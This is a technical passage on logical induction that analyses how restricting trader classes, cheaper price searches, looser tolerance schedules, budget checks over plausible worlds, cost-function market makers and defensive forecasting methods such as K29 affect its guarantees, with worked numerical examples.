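Another problem with the objection is that simple traders can together enforce relations that none of them enforces alone. Garrabrant and colleagues describe each trader as contributing a small piece of logical knowledge, without needing any opinion about which sentences are true. One trader might keep the price of φ from exceeding that of ψ, because φ implies ψ, and another might keep the price of ψ from exceeding that of χ. Together they keep the price of φ from settling above that of χ, although neither compares the two. A designer who includes hundreds of such rules knows each one but may not know what prices they jointly allow. A fair test of a hand-picked class would therefore include relations that no single trader in it enforces.

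### Results for restricted classes

Nobody seems to have worked out which properties of logical inductors still hold when the prices only have to withstand linear-time traders, or any other smaller class, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to address this. The nearest result, by Oesterheld and colleagues, concerns decisions rather than prices.

In their theory, an agent faces a series of choices. For each choice, it picks an option, estimates the option's reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. The agent must repeatedly follow the hypothesis's recommendation,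 and the rewards on those trials must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

These conditions apply to whatever set of hypotheses the designer chooses. For the set of all hypotheses that run within a given time limit, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the conditions while taking only slightly longer than the limit itself. LIA takes far longer than its traders' time limit, even with linear-time traders, because it also has to search for prices and check plausible worlds, which their agent does not do. But their agent estimates only the reward of the option it picks and does not assign probabilities to all sentences, so it does not guarantee coherence between sentences.

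Guarantees depend as closely on the hypotheses here as they do on the traders in logical induction. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays the value, 0 or 1, of a remote binary digit of π. If the agent cannot predict such digits, it should value the bet at one half. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. The bet pays one half on average, which is enough to meet that promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. The set must contain such hypotheses for arbitrarily small ε to push the estimates all the way to one half, just as a price tends to 1 ahead of proof only if the class contains a trader for every margin.

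## Finding prices and checking budgets more cheaply

Restricting the traders simplifies the supertrader, but MarketMaker must still find prices at which the supertrader gains almost nothing, and Budgeter must still work out what each trader could lose in every plausible world. A program can do both jobs with less computation. One method leaves all prices unchanged, while others loosen or remove the bound on traders' winnings.

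### Searching a grid of prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' MarketMaker tries price lists in turn until one passes its test. The obvious way to program this is to search a grid of prices. If each of ten sentences can have any price from 0 to 1 dollar in steps of 1 cent, the grid contains $101^{10}$ price lists, or about $10^{20}$. A computer that tested a billion lists per second would need about 3,500 years to try them all, and an eleventh sentence would multiply that time by 101.

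Even this grid soon becomes too coarse. Call a price list fair if the supertrader's strategy cannot gain at those prices. Suppose that when no price moves by more than a cent, none of the strategy's orders changes by more than a hundredth of a share. Rounding a fair list to the nearest cent moves each price by at most half a cent, which lets the supertrader gain up to half a cent per sentence, or 5 cents in total. This is within the tolerance of 6.25 cents on day 4 but exceeds the 3.125 cents allowed on day 5. A strategy that reacts ten times as sharply needs a grid ten times as fine, with about $10^{30}$ points.

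Testing each list can be much cheaper than in the 2016 paper, at no cost to the guarantees. The paper's method goes through all $2^k$ assignments of true and false to the $k$ sentences that the supertrader trades. But MarketMaker's test covers every assignment, including inconsistent ones in which both φ and "not φ" are true. The worst assignment is therefore easy to find one sentence at a time. If the supertrader buys a sentence, it gains most when the sentence is true, and if it sells, it gains most when the sentence is false. With $p_\varphi$ for the price of φ and $t_\varphi$ for the number of shares bought (negative for sales), its best possible gain is

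$$\sum_{\varphi}\max\big((1-p_\varphi)\,t_\varphi,\;-p_\varphi\,t_\varphi\big).$$

For example, a supertrader that buys 0.2 shares at 70 cents and sells 0.5 shares of another sentence at 10 cents can gain at most 6 cents on the first trade and 5 on the second, or 11 cents in all. For thirty sentences, this method needs thirty small calculations instead of about a billion. It accepts exactly the same price lists as before, so every theorem about LIA still holds.

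The shortcut works because MarketMaker tests prices in all worlds, including logically inconsistent ones. Suppose the supertrader always buys one share each of φ and "not φ". At 50 cents each, this purchase gains nothing in any consistent world, but MarketMaker rejects those prices because the pair would be worth 2 dollars if both sentences were true. It has to raise both prices to nearly 1 dollar, and they fall only if some trader sells the pair. MarketMaker could test only the plausible worlds, since only those matter for exploitation, but the shortcut would then no longer work.

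### Adjusting prices step by step

A program could start with one list of prices and adjust it instead of trying every list, raising the price of a sentence when the supertrader buys and lowering it when the supertrader sells. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of notes on the 2016 paper, IssaRice points out that adjusting by a fixed amount can go on forever, because one step up can make the supertrader sell and the next step down can make it buy again. To fix this, IssaRice considers shrinking the steps over time or making each step as large as the trade.

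The second remedy adds the whole trade to the price. The paper uses the same adjustment in its proof that fair prices exist, but the proof does not show that repeating the adjustment ever reaches those prices.

Suppose a trader deals in a single sentence and orders $\min(1,\max(-1,\,8-10p))$ shares at a price of $p$ dollars. The fair price is 80 cents, where the order is zero. At a price of 0 the trader buys one share, which raises the price to 1 dollar. The trader then sells one share, and the price falls back to 0. A price that starts close to the fair price can end up in the same cycle. At 79 cents the trader buys 0.1 shares, which raises the price to 89 cents. It then sells 0.9 shares, and the price drops to 0.

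Smaller steps solve this example. If the program adds only a twentieth of the trade, the price rises from 0 to 75 cents in steps of 5 cents, then halves its distance from 80 cents at each step. If there is only one sentence to price, a program can also use ordinary root-finding, which starts with a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, and repeatedly narrows the range between them.

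With two sentences, smaller steps can fail too. Let φ cost $x$ and ψ cost $y$, and suppose the supertrader orders $y-0.5$ shares of φ and $0.5-x$ shares of ψ. Both orders are zero when both prices are 50 cents. If the program adds a fraction $s$ of each trade to the price, the squared distance from the fair point after one step is

$$\big((x-0.5)+s(y-0.5)\big)^2+\big((y-0.5)-s(x-0.5)\big)^2=(1+s^2)\big((x-0.5)^2+(y-0.5)^2\big).$$

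The distance therefore grows at every step, whatever the step size. With $s=0.1$ it grows by about half a percent each time. Prices that start 1 cent away from the fair point spiral outward, and after about 800 steps one of them reaches 0 or 1 dollar. The prices then circle near the edges of the permitted range.

Shrinking the steps over time only limits how far the prices move from the fair point. If the $i$th step uses the fraction $1/i$, the distance grows and levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value.

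Averaging the prices does work in this case, because the orders depend linearly on the prices, so the order at the average price equals the average of the orders. With $s=0.01$ and a start 1 cent away from the fair point, the average of the first 10,000 price lists is within 0.03 cents of it. If a strategy's orders don't depend linearly on the prices, the order at the average price can differ from the average of the orders.

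Garrabrant and colleagues suggested, but did not test, gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a set of numbers in the direction that reduces some measure of error fastest. They did not specify the measure, but a natural choice is the supertrader's best possible gain, which can be computed with little work using the sum over sentences. In the spiral example, this gain is half the sum of the two prices' distances from 50 cents, so descent leads directly to the fair point.

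But gradient descent can get stuck where simple adjustment succeeds. Suppose a trader trades only one sentence and, at price $p$, orders $\min(0.1+|p-0.2|,\;0.9-p)$ shares. The fair price is 90 cents, where the trader orders nothing. At 20 cents it buys a tenth of a share and can gain 8 cents, and it can gain more at any nearby price. Gradient descent from any price below 50 cents therefore ends at 20 cents, which fails MarketMaker's test from day 4 onward. Simple adjustment, which adds the full trade to the price, moves it from 20 cents to 30, then 50, then 90, where it stops.

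So neither method is reliable for every strategy, and there are reasons to doubt that any fast method is. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard even at a certain fixed accuracy. A polynomial-time method for this would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time, including finding Nash equilibria in games. Searching for prices can require finding an approximate fixed point. If a strategy orders $f(P)-P$ shares at prices $P$ and can gain at most $\varepsilon^2$ at those prices, then $f$ moves $P$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $P$ is an approximate fixed point of $f$.

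A second result applies directly to methods such as gradient descent. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers a function $f(x,y)$ where one player chooses the numbers $x$ to make $f$ small and another chooses $y$ to make it large. The goal is to find a point where neither player has a direction of improvement greater than some ε. MarketMaker's test has the same form if the trader's orders are the slopes of $f$, with the sign reversed for $x$. The paper shows that any method that learns about $f$ only by evaluating it and its slopes at chosen points needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

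The spiral example fits this description, with $f=-(x-0.5)(y-0.5)$, but it is an easy case because efficient methods exist whenever $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, even though simple step-by-step adjustment may circle. The proofs use functions constructed to be hard, and ten short traders in a narrow domain may never produce anything like them.

Scarf's algorithm is an alternative that always succeeds. It divides the space of price lists into small cells and follows a path through them, though the path can still be exponentially long. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes a point that a map hardly moves from a point near an exact fixed point, which can be harder to find. MarketMaker needs only the first kind, because its test limits how much the supertrader can gain, not how far the prices are from fair ones.

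A failed search also does less harm because the program can measure the failure. The sum over sentences gives the supertrader's best possible gain for that day, whatever method found the prices. If that gain is within the tolerance, the prices are as good as those from an exhaustive search. If not, the program can restart from another list, or accept the prices and record the gain. The recorded total then replaces the 1 dollar in the bound on a trader's winnings. For ten traders with equal weights and budgets of 1 dollar, a recorded total of 3 dollars raises the limit on each capped trader's winnings from 19 dollars to 39.

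### How much gain to allow each day

LIA's tolerance halves every day, which is far stricter than necessary, because the proof only requires the tolerances to have a finite sum. A tolerance of $1/(n(n+1))$ dollars on day $n$ adds up to 1 dollar over all days, just as $2^{-n}$ does, so it gives exactly the same bounds. With ten sentences and the gentle strategy from the grid example, a sufficiently fine grid on day 30 has about $10^{37}$ points under this slower schedule and about $10^{97}$ under LIA's. An exhaustive search is infeasible in both cases, but methods that improve a price list gradually can stop much earlier under the slower schedule. Rounding errors also matter less. Standard floating-point numbers carry 53 binary digits, so from around day 53 they are too coarse to check LIA's tolerance of $2^{-n}$.

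Looser schedules weaken the bound by different amounts. The table applies the formula for a finite class to ten traders, each with a weight of 0.1 and a budget of 1 dollar.

| Tolerance on day $n$ | Tolerance on day 30 | Total over a million days | Most that one trader can win in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-n}$ dollars | about a ten-millionth of a cent | $1 | $19 |
| $1/(n(n+1))$ dollars | 0.1 cents | $1 | $19 |
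| $1/n$ dollars | 3.3 cents | $14.39 | $153 |
| 1 cent | 1 cent | $10,000 | $100,009 |

With a tolerance of $1/n$, the total grows without limit, like the logarithm of $n$, so the proof no longer shows that the prices meet the logical induction criterion for these traders. In practice, little is lost. If one of the ten traders buys a proved sentence every day, the price can be 90 cents or less on at most 1,529 of the first million days, instead of 190. The average daily gain of every trader also tends to zero or below.

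A constant tolerance of $d$ dollars limits only the average daily gain, and it can leave a price wrong forever. Suppose the trader that buys proved sentences is the only active one. With a weight of 0.1, it contributes a tenth of a share to the supertrader's order. At a price of 90 cents, the supertrader gains 1 cent a day, which a tolerance of 1 cent allows. In general, a trader with weight $w$ that buys one share a day may never push the price of a proved sentence closer to 1 dollar than $d/w$ dollars. With a weight of 0.1, getting the price to 99.9 cents would require a tolerance of a hundredth of a cent.

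Price swings are harder to limit. The trader that stores only yesterday's price earns half the square of each change, so it earns very little from small changes. With a tolerance of 1 cent, the bound does not rule out a price that moves by 45 cents every day. Reducing the tolerance to a hundredth of a cent makes the guaranteed error on proved sentences a hundred times smaller, but it lowers the limit on daily swings only tenfold, to about 4.5 cents.

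A program with a known end date avoids this trade-off. If it will run for 1,000 days, a constant tolerance of 0.1 cents a day adds up to 1 dollar, and the original limit of 19 dollars applies throughout.

### Which worlds the budget check must cover

Budgeter checks only plausible worlds, so if it used MarketMaker's shortcut and tested every assignment sentence by sentence, it would count losses that logic rules out.

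The earlier trader buys "φ or ψ" at 60 cents and sells the mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ at 30 and 40 cents, for a sure gain of 10 cents. In the impossible assignment where φ and ψ are both true and "φ or ψ" is false, it loses 1.90 dollars. With a budget of 1 dollar, Budgeter would cut the first trade to 53 percent, and the trader would gain 5.3 cents. The next day, Budgeter would shut the trader off permanently, because the full trade would already have lost more than the budget in one of the tested assignments.

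A larger budget only delays this. The trader earns about 5.3 cents per dollar of budget before it has to stop, so a budget of 100 dollars yields 5.26 dollars. LIA's endless list of budgets doesn't help either, because the weights on the budgets shrink so fast that the weighted gains have a finite total. The prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" could therefore stay inconsistent by 10 cents forever if the deductive process never settles these sentences.

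The damage is limited if the program treats proved sentences as true and refuted ones as false, and tests both truth values only for the rest. The budget check then doesn't overstate the risk of the trader that buys proved sentences. The convergence trader also works as before, because it makes its profit in cash whether or not the sentence is true. The main loss is coherence between sentences that are neither proved nor refuted.

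The program can recover some of this coherence with rules for exchanging shares. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of logical induction used such rules instead of bets on all combinations of sentences. A trader who owned equal amounts of S and "not S" could exchange them for cash. At prices of 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange the pair for 20 cents. Similar rules are possible for "and" and "or". In the example with φ and ψ, once the deductive process has shown that they exclude each other, a trader could exchange a share of "φ or ψ" for one share of each. The trader would use those two shares to cover its sales and keep 10 cents.

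*Market Logic I* pairs its own market with a simple budget rule. A trader who owes a share must keep 1 dollar in reserve, as if the price might rise to its maximum. The rule doesn't require a list of worlds. But a trader with a complicated but safe position has to find the exchanges that simplify it, and until then the reserve limits its trading just as the sentence-by-sentence check does.

Testing too few worlds causes the opposite problem. IssaRice illustrates Budgeter with a person who has 10 dollars. Alice says a trade will lose 30 dollars, and Bob says it will lose 50. If either could be right, the person must cut the trade to a fifth of its size. A check that missed Bob's scenario would allow a third of the trade, which would lose 16.67 dollars if Bob were right.

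The error can be much larger when a trader loses only in a rare world. Suppose ten sentences have no known logical connection, so all 1,024 truth assignments are plausible worlds. A trader with a budget of 1 dollar sells 100 shares of the claim that all ten are true, at 1 cent each. It loses 99 dollars in the world where the claim is true and gains 1 dollar in each of the other 1,023. If Budgeter tests 50 worlds at random, it misses the losing world about 95 percent of the time and allows the whole sale. Testing every world would have limited the sale to about one share.

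If another trader with a budget of 1 dollar buys those 100 shares and all ten sentences turn out to be true, it wins 99 dollars, which exceeds the limit of 19 dollars for a class of ten traders. MarketMaker cannot prevent this, because the two orders cancel out and the supertrader gains nothing.

The example breaks the step in the proof that turns a winning trader into a winning supertrader. That step requires the combined losses of all the other budgeted traders to be limited. If reckless traders can overspend on one group of sentences after another, another trader can win without limit while the supertrader breaks even. MarketMaker still prevents the supertrader from exploiting the prices, but this no longer prevents individual traders from doing so. Drawing new worlds each day doesn't fix this, because Budgeter may detect an excessive risk only after the trader has taken it.

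An exact check can be fast when the sentences fall into groups that nothing in the deductive process connects so far, as they often do. The worst world for a trader then combines the worst case from each group. For thirty sentences in ten unrelated groups of three, the program can examine eight assignments per group, or 80 in total, instead of about a billion. To find the right scaling factor, it can try one half, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on, adding up the worst cases each time. Twenty rounds require examining 1,600 assignments. When the deductive process connects all the sentences, the check is again a hard search problem.

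### Market makers that update after each trade

Prediction markets with an automated market maker don't need to search for fair prices. The market maker quotes a price, accepts a trade, and then adjusts the price. Traders see the current price before placing an order, so there is no circularity to resolve and their strategies don't need to be continuous.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, analyse market makers that use a cost function $C(q)$. Here $q$ lists how many shares of each outcome traders hold, and exactly one of the $N$ outcomes will occur. A trader who buys a bundle $r$ pays $C(q+r)-C(q)$, and the current price of an outcome is the rate at which $C$ rises as traders buy it. The best-known example is the logarithmic market scoring rule, whose cost function is

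$$C(q)=\beta\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{q_i/\beta}.$$

A larger constant β makes prices move more slowly, but it also raises the most the market maker can lose, which is $\beta\ln N$ dollars. For a single sentence, the two outcomes are true and false, and both start at 50 cents. With β = 10, a trader who buys ten shares of "true" pays 6.20 dollars and raises the price to 73 cents. The market maker can lose at most 6.93 dollars on this sentence.

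This gives a bound much like MarketMaker's. The traders' combined winnings are at most 6.93 dollars, so if there are ten traders and each can lose at most 1 dollar, no trader can win more than 15.93 dollars. The budgets still need enforcing, so cost functions do not remove the difficulties with plausible worlds.

The bound, however, applies to what traders actually pay. In the example, the buyer pays an average of 62 cents per share because the price rises during the purchase. The logical induction criterion lets a trader buy any number of shares at the listed price. Such a trader may be able to exploit the closing prices in a cost-function market, which may also leave other traders wanting to trade again.

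Prices also don't have to settle. The two-sentence strategy that made prices spiral can do the same here. With separate markets for φ and ψ and β = 2.5, each trade near the fair point moves the price by about a tenth of the order, as in the earlier example. However long the prices circle, the trader can win at most 3.47 dollars from the two markets. The cost depends only on the shares held, so if nobody else trades in a market, a trader that returns to an earlier position there has neither gained nor lost money since it last held that position.

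Keeping prices coherent between sentences means examining many worlds again. Separate markets need little computation but ignore logic. A single logarithmic market over all assignments always has coherent prices, but with $k$ independent sentences its cost function has $2^k$ terms. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2012), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, report that even pricing the claim that two given events both happen is #P-hard in such a market, meaning at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Changing the cost function may not help. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that pricing is also #P-hard for a different type of market maker, and one of the paper's approximations can be wrong by a factor of 64.

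Abernethy and colleagues note that if prices are estimated from randomly chosen outcomes, two quotes for the same share may differ even if nobody has traded in between, and traders can profit from the difference. They instead choose prices by convex optimisation over the set of coherent price lists. If that set is too complicated to describe, they replace it with a larger, simpler one. The market maker may then quote incoherent prices that traders can exploit, but its worst-case loss remains bounded. Considering too many possibilities is therefore safe here, whereas in Budgeter it stops useful traders from trading.

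Chen and Vaughan's main result connects these markets to a standard problem in machine learning. In that problem, a learner divides its trust among $N$ experts each day, and then each expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the trust-weighted average of these losses. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Chen and Vaughan turn any cost-function market into a learner. They treat each expert as an outcome, sell a small number of shares of each expert in proportion to its loss, and use the resulting prices as the learner's weights.

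Let $B$ be the market maker's largest possible loss, let κ limit how fast prices respond to trades, and let ε be the number of shares sold per unit of loss. Each day's trade is small, so what the market charges differs from the value at the quoted prices by at most $\varepsilon^2\kappa/2$. Adding this up over $n$ days and dividing by ε gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{B}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon\kappa n}{2},\qquad\text{which is}\quad\sqrt{2B\kappa n}\quad\text{for the best choice of }\varepsilon .$$

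For the logarithmic rule, β cancels and the bound becomes $2\sqrt{n\ln N}$. With ten experts, the regret is at most 96 over 1,000 days and about 3,035 over a million days. The bound on average daily regret falls from 0.096 to 0.003, but total regret can keep growing. A logical inductor has to meet the stricter requirement that each trader's total winnings stay finite.

The market maker keeps its regret low by changing prices gradually. Chen and Vaughan describe two experts whose losses start at one half and 0 and then alternate between 0 and 1 in opposite order, so that whichever expert has done better so far does worse the next day. A learner that always follows the current leader loses 1 every day from the second day on, while each expert loses only about half as much. The learner jumps between experts just as the price jumped between 0 and 1 dollar. A convex cost function prevents this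 by penalizing the learner for putting too much weight on one expert. This method is called "Follow the Regularized Leader".

Other learning methods can be built into a market in the same way. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) introduces a market whose traders collectively carry out a form of gradient descent. Each step in a prediction market is a trade and is final, whereas the 2016 paper suggested using gradient descent to search for one day's fair prices given all the traders' strategies.

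Chen and Vaughan's guarantee also compares the learner with less demanding opponents than logical induction does. The experts are fixed options, while a trader in logical induction can react to the current prices. The learner also observes every expert's loss at the end of each day, whereas in logical induction the proof that settles a bet may arrive much later or never.

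## Pricing one question at a time

A forecaster who gives the chance of rain each morning and sees the weather each evening has an easier task than LIA, because the forecaster sets only one price at a time and soon learns the answer. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a method for this task that, like LIA, chooses prices so that a bettor cannot profit from them. The method runs quickly on an ordinary computer.

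### A price at which the sceptic bets nothing

Vovk and colleagues treat forecasting as a game. In each round, a sceptic announces a betting rule, a continuous function $S(p)$ that gives the number of shares the sceptic would buy at price $p$, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then picks the price, and the event either happens ($y=1$) or doesn't ($y=0$). The sceptic gains $S(p)(y-p)$ dollars.

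The forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from making a gain. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster sets the price at 1 dollar, where buying a share can't make a profit. If the sceptic would sell at every price, the forecaster sets it at 0. Otherwise, there is a price at which the sceptic orders nothing, by the intermediate value theorem. This works even if an adversary sees the price before deciding whether the event happens. The forecaster's task is the same as MarketMaker's for a single sentence, with the intermediate value theorem in place of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

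The forecaster can find the price by bisection. Suppose the sceptic orders $1-2p^2$ shares at price $p$, buying one share if the price is 0 and selling one if it is 1 dollar. At 50 cents the sceptic buys half a share, so the right price is higher. At 75 cents the sceptic sells an eighth of a share, so the right price is between 50 and 75 cents. Each further trial halves the range. After nine trials the range is 1/512 of a dollar wide, and its midpoint, 70.80 cents, is within 0.1 cents of the exact answer, 70.71 cents. At that midpoint price the sceptic can gain at most 0.18 cents.

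Vovk and colleagues used ten bisection steps per forecast in their experiments. Each time LIA's tolerance halves, bisection needs about one more step, whereas a grid search needs twice as many points.

The betting rule has to be continuous for the same reason as in logical induction. Vovk and colleagues discuss an example by the statistician Philip Dawid in which events priced below 50 cents always happen and all others never do, as with the sentence χ in the earlier example. No forecaster can match prices to frequencies exactly in this case, and a defensive forecaster's prices approach 50 cents. A continuous rule can't profit much there, because it has to place nearly the same order just below 50 cents as just above.

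### Why the choice of sceptic matters

The guarantee is only as useful as the betting rule. Suppose the sceptic looks only at totals, buying whenever more events have happened so far than the forecasts predicted and ignoring the current price. Perdomo and Recht (2025) point out in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that a forecaster can defeat this sceptic by starting with a price of 0, then setting each price to 1 dollar if the previous event happened and 0 if it didn't. The predicted total never differs from the actual total by more than one event. But if the events alternate, starting with one that happens, every forecast is completely wrong.

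Even true probabilities do worse on this test than forecasting that each outcome will repeat the last. Over a million tosses of a fair coin, a constant forecast of 50 percent typically misses the total number of heads by several hundred, while repeating the last toss misses by at most one. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk shows that more demanding versions of the method can also match the observed frequencies more closely than true probabilities would. He assumes that true probabilities must be better in some other way, but leaves open which.

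### The K29 algorithm

A more demanding sceptic also checks whether events priced near 30 cents happen about 30 percent of the time, and does the same for every other price. The K29 algorithm, which adapts a proof published by Kolmogorov in 1929, combines a whole family of bettors who make such checks. Let $x_n$ stand for whatever the forecaster knows about question $n$. The combined betting rule is

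$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}K\big((p,x_n),(p_i,x_i)\big)\,(y_i-p_i).$$

The function $K$, called a kernel, measures how similar the current question and trial price are to an earlier question and its price. The sceptic therefore buys if similar past events happened more often than their prices predicted.

This small example ignores $x$ and defines the similarity of two prices as $e^{-(p-p')^2/0.04}$. Prices 10 cents apart then have a similarity of 0.78, and prices 40 cents apart 0.02. Suppose that one event priced at 30 cents happened and another priced at 60 cents did not. The errors are +0.7 and −0.6. The sceptic buys at low trial prices, where the first error has more weight, and sells at high ones, where the second does. The weighted errors cancel at about 46 cents, which is the next forecast.

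To see how one formula can represent many bettors, let bettor $j$ buy $f_j(p,x)$ shares, and let $G_j$ be that bettor's total winnings so far. If $K(a,b)=\sum_j f_j(a)f_j(b)$, the formula above equals $\sum_j G_j f_j$. In other words, the sceptic adds up all the bettors' orders after multiplying each by its bettor's winnings, and reverses the orders of those who have lost money. In each round, $G_j$ changes by $f_j\,(y-p)$, so the sum of the squared winnings changes by

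$$2\,(y-p)\sum_j G_jf_j\;+\;(y-p)^2\sum_j f_j^2 .$$

The first term is twice the sceptic's gain, which the forecaster keeps at or below zero. Only the second term can increase the sum, so after $N$ rounds

$$\sum_j G_j^2\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-p_n)^2\,K\big((p_n,x_n),(p_n,x_n)\big).$$

With ten bettors who each trade at most one share per round, the right-hand side is at most $10N$. No bettor can then win more than $\sqrt{10N}$ dollars, which is 100 dollars over 1,000 rounds and about 3,162 over a million.

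The program needs only the kernel, not a list of the bettors, so the family can be infinite. Perdomo and Recht use a kernel from Vovk's paper that covers every bettor whose order depends only on the price, never exceeds one share, and changes by at most a tenth of a share when the price changes by 10 cents. Their limit on what any of these bettors can win over $N$ rounds is $\sqrt{2N}$ dollars, or 1,414 dollars over a million rounds. Vovk's variant K29\*, which adds a slight pull towards 50 percent, lowers this to about $0.82\sqrt N$, or 816 dollars.

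These limits on winnings are also limits on miscalibration. If a bettor buys one share of every event priced between 25 and 35 cents, their winnings in dollars equal the number of those events that happened minus the number predicted. A continuous rule has to taper its purchases at the edges of this range. If it does so over 2 cents on either side, Vovk's inequality limits the total error to 4,083 events over a million rounds. If 100,000 of the forecasts fall in the range, the frequency of the events is within about 4 percentage points of their average price. The calibration theorem for logical inductors doesn't give a numerical bound on this error.

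Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that growth proportional to $\sqrt N$ is unavoidable. They construct an adversary who draws each outcome at random and makes the event more likely than not whenever past events have happened more often than predicted. The forecaster can correct the accumulated error by overpricing the event, but this loses money to a bettor who buys below 50 cents and sells above. If the forecaster instead lets the error reach $\sqrt N/3$, the adversary repeats the same outcome in every remaining round, so the error can't shrink again. Against this adversary, the most successful bettor wins at least $0.058\sqrt N$ dollars on average, or 58 dollars over a million rounds.

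The bettors in K29 have no budgets, so their winnings can grow without limit, unlike those of a trader in logical induction. Vovk and colleagues begin with a version in which each bettor has an account that can never fall below zero. If ten bettors start with 10 cents each, the forecaster keeps their total from exceeding 1 dollar, so no bettor can gain more than 90 cents, or 9 dollars per dollar staked. The corresponding limit for ten equal traders with MarketMaker was 19 dollars, because the daily tolerances added 10. This version becomes K29 when the bets are vanishingly small compared with the accounts. K29 loses the finite limit on winnings, but its formula is easy to compute.

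### Cost and performance

To price question $n$, K29 evaluates a sum of $n-1$ terms at each trial price. With ten trial prices, the millionth forecast takes about ten million similarity calculations. If the family consists of $d$ known bettors, the program can store their $d$ running totals instead. Perdomo and Recht note that the computation per forecast then depends on $d$ and hardly on the number of past rounds.

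In the 2005 experiments, K29's forecasts for 1,000 random bits were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially uses the frequency of ones so far. Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29 lowered its forecasts fairly quickly once the zeros began, then raised them again during the ones but lingered around 50 percent.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, replace the fixed family of bettors with a learning algorithm that looks for patterns in the forecaster's errors. They also check whether the errors are related to the forecasts, and find each price with a one-dimensional search as before. They compared this method with four others, each of which maintains 100 learners, on real data about electricity, room occupancy, airlines and banking. It had the lowest squared error on the first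 two and essentially tied for the lowest on the airline data. On the banking data, its squared error was within 0.001 of that of a combination of the other four. Those four methods took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

### What logical induction adds to the problem

A defensive forecaster learns the answer to each question before pricing the next. Every bet is settled in cash at the end of the round, so a budget check has to cover only two outcomes instead of every plausible world. The forecaster also prices each question only once, so it has no counterpart to convergence or self-trust, which concern successive prices of the same sentence.

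Bisection works because there is only one price to find, so each trial shows whether the right price is higher or lower. With two prices, the order for one sentence can depend on the price of the other, as in the example where prices spiralled outward. The theorem still extends to outcomes with many possible values, including any finite set of combinations of truth values, through a lemma by Takemura presented in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. For each betting rule of a suitable kind, the forecaster can choose a probability distribution over the outcomes that prevents the sceptic from gaining.

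*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to compute such forecasts efficiently for several kinds of outcome. One example is a joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states. Over time, its average errors tend to zero, both for each state's rainfall and for how rainfall in any two states varies together. The forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random, and the guarantee holds on average over these choices. The computation per round grows polynomially with the number of quantities and only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But in the rainfall example, all 50 figures arrive at the end of each day, before the next forecast.

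Logical induction also has to keep the prices of related sentences consistent before those sentences are decided. Prices set separately can be inconsistent even for a sentence and its negation. Suppose a new sentence $\varphi_n$ is priced each day, and it is true on odd days and false on even days. One forecaster always prices $\varphi_n$ at 50 cents. Another prices "not $\varphi_n$" at 0 on odd days and 1 dollar on even days. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on odd days a trader can buy both shares for 50 cents and receive 1 dollar, and on even days the trader can sell both for 1.50 dollars and pay out 1 dollar, making a riskless profit of 50 cents every day.

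Neither forecaster's sceptic can make this profit, because it requires trading both sentences together. A programmer can fix this case by pricing only $\varphi_n$ and setting the other price to 1 dollar minus that. A forecast that gives probabilities to all four combinations of truth values for two sentences also respects "and", "or" and "not" automatically. For many sentences, though, this requires the same exponential computation as a single market over all assignments.

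### Late and missing answers

K29 corrects its past errors, which can be measured only once the answers arrive. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies forecasting when answers can take longer and longer to arrive. All three also co-wrote the logical induction paper. They wanted to use the results of smaller computations to predict the results of ones too large to run.

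They show that average regret, the usual measure of success, does not work in this setting. In their example, a forecaster predicts a fair coin toss once before seeing the result, a second toss 10 times, a third 100 times, and so on. The best possible forecast is always 50 percent, which has a squared error of 0.25. The first four coins take 1,111 predictions, so the best forecaster's total error is about 278. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 when right and 1 when wrong. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler's total error is at most 111, even if the first three were all tails. The best forecaster's total is then at least 167 higher, an average regret of about 0.15 per prediction or more.

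The same can happen with every later coin, because each accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far. If the comparison set also includes a gambler who always predicts tails, one of the two gamblers beats the 50 percent forecaster by this margin after every coin. A forecaster could avoid this only by leaning towards the correct side of every fair coin, so no forecaster's average regret can tend to zero.

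K29's calibration bound fails for the same reason. If it prices the fourth coin at 50 cents all 1,000 times and the coin lands heads, a bettor who buys one share each time wins 500 dollars on that coin alone. With prompt answers, K29 could have limited this bettor's winnings to about 33 dollars over all 1,111 rounds. In logical induction, Budgeter would allow these purchases only if the bettor had a budget of at least 500 dollars.

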